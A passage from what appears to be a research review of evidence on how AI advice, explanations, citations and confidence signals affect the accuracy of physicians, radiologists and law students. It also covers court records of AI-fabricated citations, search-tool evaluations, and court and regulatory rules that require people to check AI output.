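Doctors also follow wrong advice that comes without citations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

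The suggestions in that experiment did not come from a language model, but advice from language models can do similar harm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o's advice, which about 70% did. One group's advice contained deliberate errors, and that group had significantly lower diagnostic scores despite the training.

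An explanation could help a reader notice such errors or make them more convincing. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized trial with 111 medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so a supervisor could not have reliably found the errors by asking how sure they were.

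People without medical training may be even more vulnerable than clinicians. Xuhai Xu, Haoyu Hu and colleagues studied skin diagnosis in *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* (2026; discussed in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*). Digital Health Insights reports that participants who saw explanations often became more confident whether or not the AI was right. Even deliberately poor explanations could raise confidence in a wrong answer, though clinicians were harder to persuade.

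Citations can have a similar effect on lay readers. Chanda and colleagues mention an experiment in which citations raised non-experts' stated trust in a model's answers even when the citations were random.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats for explanations in radiology in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses and relied on the model most appropriately when it explained its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice, although radiologists are used to such lists. The panels of models discussed earlier did best at producing lists of diagnoses. Even if these lists are more likely to contain the right diagnosis, clinicians may still need an explanation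 of how to choose from them.

Two broader reviews also suggest that explanations do not reliably help. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarizes a review of 45 studies, which found that explanations can increase trust but may also lead clinicians to accept wrong recommendations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. The radiology result is an exception, but it comes from one specialty.

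### Confidence signals

A confidence signal could prompt a physician to check an answer more carefully. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a signal that combined three models' estimates. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to see ChatGPT's recommendations with or without the signal. Each physician diagnosed six cases and could choose whether to read the recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

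According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the three ratings. The signal is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests, orange if it is above that accuracy but below 100%, and green only at 100%. The physicians also see ChatGPT's usual accuracy, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.

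Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70%, which average 85%, produce a red light, and even ratings of 100%, 100% and 97%, which average 99%, produce an orange one. The rules make it hard for a recommendation to look completely safe, which is sensible given how often models are overconfident.

Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning, including their lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and their next steps. Qazi and colleagues found that physicians with the signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is fairly good evidence that the whole display helped, but which part helped is less clear because the same physicians saw both the light and ChatGPT's usual accuracy.

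The benefit might be smaller in practice. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so a warning was useful far more often than it would be with a more accurate model. The researchers also inserted the errors deliberately, and other models may detect such errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. If all three models are wrong about a treatment in the same way, their confidence could turn the light green for wrong advice. The 7.6 points are also an average over cases with right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether the light made physicians reject good recommendations as well as bad ones.

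The 7.6-point difference in the trial by Qazi and colleagues cannot be compared directly with the 11.8-point improvement in the study of CORA. Both groups in the trial could read the model's advice, so the difference measures the effect of the confidence display. The improvement with CORA combines the effects of the advice, the citations and the chance to reconsider. A trial could compare citations and confidence signals directly by giving four groups of physicians the same right and wrong advice with citations, with a confidence signal, with both or with neither, and measuring RAIR and RSR in each group.

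Physicians may need to see a model's measured accuracy because they have trouble judging it from the model's answers. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians score and rank models' and other physicians' analyses of nine clinical cases. The physicians generally considered models with higher benchmark scores more capable, but they perceived smaller differences between models as the scores rose. They may have missed real differences between strong models, or the benchmarks may have measured differences that matter little in clinical reasoning. In either case, physicians' impressions would be a poor substitute for a record of the model's accuracy.

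General warnings may be less useful than a signal that changes from case to case. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an experiment on AI disclaimers, analysed 378 responses to paragraphs of advice. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and participants generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer they saw. They differed widely in how much they thought the disclaimers had influenced them. If a disclaimer appears with every answer, even a reader who takes it seriously cannot use it to decide which answers to check.

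### Law students with and without sources

Trials in law have mostly measured the quality of the work and how quickly it is done. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to do realistic tasks with or without GPT-4 and graded the results without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, report evidence from an experiment with 206 law students that AI can make legal work more efficient.

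In a later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) assigned law students to work with Vincent AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. Vincent uses retrieval-augmented generation to draw on legal sources, and users can check its output against them. LawSites' *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports the results for 127 students and six tasks. The table gives the improvements over working without AI.

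| Result | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Higher quality (four of six tasks) | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Less time (five of six tasks) | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Hallucinations in the submitted work | 3 | 11 |

The quality gains came mainly from clearer, better organized and more professional writing, though o1-preview also deepened the analysis in three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed for both tools, except when students used o1-preview on a task about a single document they had received. Access to legal sources therefore did not clearly make the students' work more accurate, and a supervisor should not assume that a more polished memo gets the law right.

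Vincent's lower number of hallucinations is encouraging. An earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students who used Vincent produced about as many hallucinations as those who worked without AI. But the counts are small. If both tools were equally likely to produce hallucinations, 14 independent errors would split 11 to 3 or more unevenly about 6% of the time.

The lower number of hallucinations may also have several causes. The researchers counted hallucinations in the submitted work, so Vincent may have produced fewer, or its sources may have helped students catch more of them. Vincent's ready-made prompts could also have improved its answers. To test the effect of the sources alone, researchers could give students the same tool with its links switched on or off and record how often students opened them.

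In a newer trial, Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues had about 100 students combine legal sources, then apply them to a client's problem, then revise a memo, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. The problem concerned restrictions that remain attached to personal property when it changes hands. According to Midwest Frontier AI, students who used AI for the first task wrote better memos and finished faster. They also did better on a later task in which neither group could use AI. The researchers had predicted that early use of AI would weaken the students' understanding.

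This suggests that a model's summary can help people learn from sources, at least when they have to apply the law themselves afterwards. AI was less helpful with existing drafts. TaxProf Blog reports that it tended to improve weak first drafts but make the best ones worse. Students with strong drafts may have accepted changes they should have rejected, much as some physicians gave up right answers. But part of this pattern could be chance, because an unusually high or low grade tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Measuring how much of the decline AI caused would require comparing these drafts with equally strong drafts that students revised without it.

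## Records from courts and clinics

Language model use leaves a better public record in courts than in clinics, because the opposing party reads what a litigant files and judges explain many of their decisions in writing. When a physician relies on a bad citation, usually no public document records it, so most of the evidence from clinics comes from tests of search tools and from interviews.

### The court record so far

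The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions about false material from AI. It includes decisions where the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, usually an invented case, and a few where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The database had 1,522 entries in a version whose latest decision dates from 8 April 2026. By 19 October it had 2,203, and Demir notes that 1,264 of those were from 2026. In June, Liu and colleagues, who combined Charlotin's data with their own searches, reported finding more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations.

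People without a lawyer account for most of the American entries. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 885 entries for self-represented litigants and 587 for lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The classification seems fairly reliable. For an analysis published by Stanford CIS (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn downloaded 117 American entries involving lawyers or their staff and removed only three, two because they concerned self-represented litigants and one because it was a duplicate.

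Many entries record only a warning. According to Vaquill's count, courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers, and 158 entries list a payment of more than one dollar. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though these figures include both penalties and the other side's legal fees.

When a lawyer files fabricated material, the client may suffer more than the lawyer. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York decided to enter judgment against a company in a trademark case because its lawyer had repeatedly filed invented cases and misattributed quotations, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026). Self-represented litigants can also lose their cases. An Oregon appeals court dismissed one person's challenge to a state utility commission decision because of fabricated citations. New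 York's state courts have been more lenient. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that they have not imposed large fines on people without a lawyer.

Courts also consider how lawyers respond once someone notices the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the case with the largest payment, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that had relied on them, leaving those statements without any support. The court called this a coverup.

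### Commercial tools and judges' own errors

Some recorded errors involve AI tools sold to lawyers. Demir reports that in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided in October 2026, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Charlotin lists two similar cases from the spring in which lawyers had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. In *United States v. Farris*, the errors were two false quotations and an invented piece of legal commentary. The court disqualified the lawyer, who received no pay for the work already done. In *Heimkes*, the errors included an invented case and one that a later court had overturned, and the lawyer had to pay $55,597.

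These cases show that it is unsafe for a lawyer to skip the check even when the tool comes from a trusted publisher. They do not show which tools make the most errors. The database lists the tool as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. ChatGPT is named most often, but lawyers may also use it most. Even a named tool may not be the source of the error. The lawyer in *Fletcher* mentioned two legal research products, and the court did not determine which had produced the false citations.

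Judges have made similar mistakes. Chuck Grassley, chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, publicly criticised two judges over faulty rulings, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. National Magazine describes a Quebec judgment that appears to cite fictitious cases, though nobody has established whether AI was responsible.

A false citation in a judgment may do more harm than one in a brief, because later readers treat judgments as authority. Even a judge who quotes a fake case to condemn it can spread it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how, about three years earlier, two legal databases carried the text of a fake case that a real opinion had reproduced. Citations in that text led to other fake cases. Within days the databases replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers, so readers could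 still inspect the fake case without mistaking it for real.

### What the record leaves out

An error enters the database only if somebody notices it, a court discusses it and Charlotin learns of the decision. The 1,264 decisions from 2026 would imply about 2,500 faulty filings if courts discuss half of all such filings, and about 25,000 if they discuss one in 20. Neither figure would give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI.

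The record probably also overstates the share of fabrications, because invented cases are easier to spot than misstated holdings. Of the 50 latest decisions in the April version, 42 involved something fabricated and 23 involved a misrepresented source or rule, with 18 involving both. In the audit of Colombian law, models cited a real but unsuitable provision 28 times as often as an invented one. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ in country, models and method.

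A rising count could mean that more people use AI, that they check its output less, or that judges have become more alert. The experiment with eight ChatGPT models suggests that the models have not steadily improved, but it cannot separate these causes. Sanctions also lag behind filings. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware sanctioned two lawyers over a brief from the year before.

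The database also leaves out most of the work of checking citations. Liu and colleagues point out that when the person filing a document does not check its citations, this work passes to the opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges. In one Texas case described by Bloomberg Law, the only real case a lawyer's brief cited was one the opposing side had supplied. Someone had to search for the others before the court could be sure they did not exist.

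### Thirty answers to one question

Judges can also use models to help interpret the law. In *United States v. Deleon*, decided in September 2024, a federal appeals court considered whether a robbery victim had been "physically restrained", which would increase the robber's sentence under federal guidelines. The court's opinion, by Rosenbaum (2024), followed binding earlier decisions. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote separately to question those decisions. According to TheLawyerMag's *US 11th Circuit judge explores AI's role in interpreting multi-word legal terms*, he doubted that the phrase fits a victim who obeys an armed robber without any physical contact.

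American judges often look for the ordinary meaning of a legal text, but standard dictionaries may define "physically" and "restrained" without defining "physically restrained". Newsom therefore asked models what the phrase means, and noticed that the wording of the answer changed slightly when he repeated the question. According to AEI, he then ran what he called "a humble little mini-experiment", in which he put the same question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each and compared the 30 answers.

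Newsom found that the answers shared a "common core" despite differences in wording, which reassured him that the models were tracking ordinary usage. He also argued that a survey of millions of Americans would probably produce similar small differences, so some variation was a reason for more confidence in the method. Greenberg Traurig (2024) stresses that he recommended models as a complement to other tools of interpretation, not a replacement. The answers did not affect the outcome, which depended on precedent.

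The experiment was a sensible way to check whether the first answer was a fluke, which asking once could not show. The comparison with a survey is much weaker, because a survey collects answers from different people, while ten runs of one model are draws from the same set of probabilities. How much those draws vary depends partly on the temperature setting, which is unrelated to how Americans use a phrase.

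Agreement between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is somewhat better evidence, but their developers train them on much of the same kind of text. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In *LLMs as a Jury*, errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between samples from one model and 0.47 between models from different developers. Each of Newsom's answers has nine companions from the same model and 20 from other models, so at those correlations the number of effective votes would be

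$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{30}{1 + 9(0.68) + 20(0.47)} \approx 1.8$$

The correlations come from other kinds of questions, mainly mathematics, so the true figure for word meanings could be quite different. By the same calculation, further repetitions would add little, since even 1,000 answers from each model would give an effective number of only about 1.9.

A third difficulty is that Newsom asked for a definition, but the dispute was about how to apply one. Thirty models could agree that restraint means physically limiting someone's movement and still disagree about whether pointing a gun at someone does so. Small changes in how a judge describes the robbery might change the answer, and repeating the same wording cannot reveal that. A stronger test would vary the wording, describe several borderline situations and compare the models' answers with those of a representative group of people.

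### Clinical search tools in six countries

OpenEvidence is a search tool for health professionals that answers medical questions with references to published research. In *Promise or Precaution*, Benjamin, Masters and colleagues (2026) tested it with 11 clinicians in the United States, Canada, Uruguay, Kenya, Taiwan and Oman. The clinicians entered up to ten hypothetical cases in their own fields, told the tool where they worked, and gave its answers 80 ratings in total.

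The answers did well on general quality, and clinicians judged them completely or almost entirely accurate in 88% of ratings. Fewer ratings were as favourable for comprehensiveness (73%) and for argument and evidence (75%). The clearest weakness was that the answers did not adapt to the patient's location. The references were overwhelmingly from the United States, with none from the Global South. The answer about a child with a fever in Kenya did not mention malaria, and the answer about a heart attack in Canada did not cite the Canadian guideline.

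These omissions show that an answer can be accurate and well referenced but still unsafe. Checking each claim against its source would not reveal that malaria is missing, because the answer makes no claim about it. Kenyan clinicians would notice the omission at once, but the danger may be greater in less familiar cases, where the physician is asking because they don't know what the list should contain.

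The numerical comparison between countries is less reliable. Only three of the eleven clinicians were American, four of the others worked in Taiwan, and the raters were also the study's authors. The paper gives two different p-values (0.02 and 0.001) for the difference in the tool's overall value. Benjamin and colleagues call the study exploratory and note that two larger evaluations in the United States reached opposite conclusions on whether OpenEvidence outperforms general models.

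### Restricting where a tool may search

One way to improve the sources is to choose them before the model writes. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck tested this in March 2025 with three versions of the search assistant Perplexity. The 130 test questions were based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines. Each version answered every question four times with access to the whole web and four times with access to only the academy's website and journals. Neurologists graded the answers without knowing which tool had produced them.

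| Tool | Correct with the whole web | Correct with two neurology sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

OpenEvidence, which searches its own collection of medical literature, answered 82% of the questions correctly. A general assistant with a well-chosen list of sources could therefore match a specialised medical tool, at least on these questions. None of the tools had a meaningful problem with invented sources, so their differences came from what they found and how they used it.

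The restriction helped the weakest version most. When Sonar cited at least one non-professional source, such as a blog or news site, its odds of a better grade were about half as high. The strongest version's grades did not clearly depend on the type of source, perhaps because it was better at ignoring poor ones. For the two stronger versions, the restriction mostly turned inaccurate or incomplete answers into correct ones and barely reduced the share of plainly wrong answers.

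The design favoured the restriction, because the questions came from the same organisation as the permitted sites. Masanneck suggests repeating the test with European guidelines as the only source. A list of excellent American sources would have improved many answers in the neurology test, but the results from Kenya and Canada suggest it could make the problem with local diseases and guidelines worse. The right list depends on the patient's location as well as the medical field.

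References can also change between searches. Librarians at the University of Toronto asked OpenEvidence's in-depth search tool about cervical screening in April 2026 and again four weeks later. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, report that the first answer had 13 references and the second had 23. New research may be a good reason to change an answer, but a physician who needs to explain a decision later may be unable to retrieve the evidence that supported it. Anyone who relies on such an answer would benefit from saving it with its references.

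### How physicians say they check

Super, Bawa and Asan (2026), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, interviewed eight Dutch and seven American primary care physicians who had used language models at work. The interviews took place in the first half of 2025. The physicians described several kinds of check:

- comparing the answer with their own knowledge or gut feeling
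- asking the model follow-up questions to challenge it
- looking at who published the cited sources and what methods they used
- looking up the answer in a guidebook

The last of these is the most independent. One Dutch physician did not know why a patient was very ill. The model suggested a rare disease, which the physician then confirmed in a guidebook. This gave the physician a reason to believe the diagnosis that did not depend on the model.

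The other checks can miss errors. Gut feeling can catch a strange answer, but one physician pointed out that a wrong answer may look right. Challenging the model may not help unless it receives new evidence. In the MedQA experiment on unanimous answers, telling a small model to challenge its answer changed nothing until the system also supplied texts. The same physician grew suspicious when Perplexity cited a website he considered unreliable. An unreliable source is a useful warning sign, but the citation audits repeatedly found that a reputable source can also fail to support the claim.

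Several physicians were aware of these limits. The Dutch physicians had learned to specify Dutch standards, because the models otherwise tended to follow American ones. An American physician worried that people would get into the habit of accepting recommendations without noticing mistakes. Another expected a court to have more sympathy for a doctor who had followed a standard textbook than for one who had followed ChatGPT.

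The interviews are good evidence that physicians use these checks, but not of how often they do so on a busy day, because the researchers did not observe them at work. A third of the physicians had a significant IT role or specialist IT knowledge, so the group may be more careful or more enthusiastic than most physicians. Logs of which sources physicians opened before acting would give a better estimate of how often they check.

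### What the rules require

American lawyers had a duty to check their filings before language models existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, whatever tool helped to write it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, which Vaquill quotes, says that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, but it sets no fixed amount. For example, a lawyer may need to check a summary of a familiar contract less closely than a list of unfamiliar cases. The opinion also tells managing lawyers to set clear policies for their firms.

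Newer court rules are more specific. According to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, Connecticut's judges now require lawyers and self-represented litigants to independently verify all citations, authorities and evidence that come from generative AI, and threaten to end the case of anyone who does not. UNC Law Library quotes another 2026 rule, which requires filings to include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". In a New York case described by Ropes & Gray, a party that used generative AI had to sign a certificate of review and accuracy, or the court would strike the filing.

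California and Texas were considering similar changes in 2026. Demir reports that California's bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that authorities exist and are accurate. The Texas proposal would make anyone who signs a filing vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Because it covers holdings, confirming that each case exists would not be enough. But the federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher* had considered requiring certificates and declined.

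Checking a citation properly means opening the authority, finding the quotation on the cited page, confirming the court decided what the filing says, and making sure no later decision has overruled it. This is routine for someone with a subscription to a legal database, but a self-represented litigant may have the same duty without that access. Extending the rules to these litigants without giving them a free way to check citations may therefore lead to more sanctions without making their filings much more accurate.

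Under the U.S. 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that gives recommendations to health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. A developer who wants the exemption therefore has to provide more than the answer alone. The exemption does not cover advice intended for patients.

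European regulators increasingly treat medical language models as devices, according to Masanneck. Prof Valmed, the first such system to receive European certification, provides transparent links to its evidence. Both approaches let a physician check an answer, but neither ensures that the physician has time to do so or judges the evidence correctly. In the dermatology study, physicians who thought a passage supported the model's wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one. A developer could test for this before release by giving physicians some wrong answers with plausible references and recording how many they reject.
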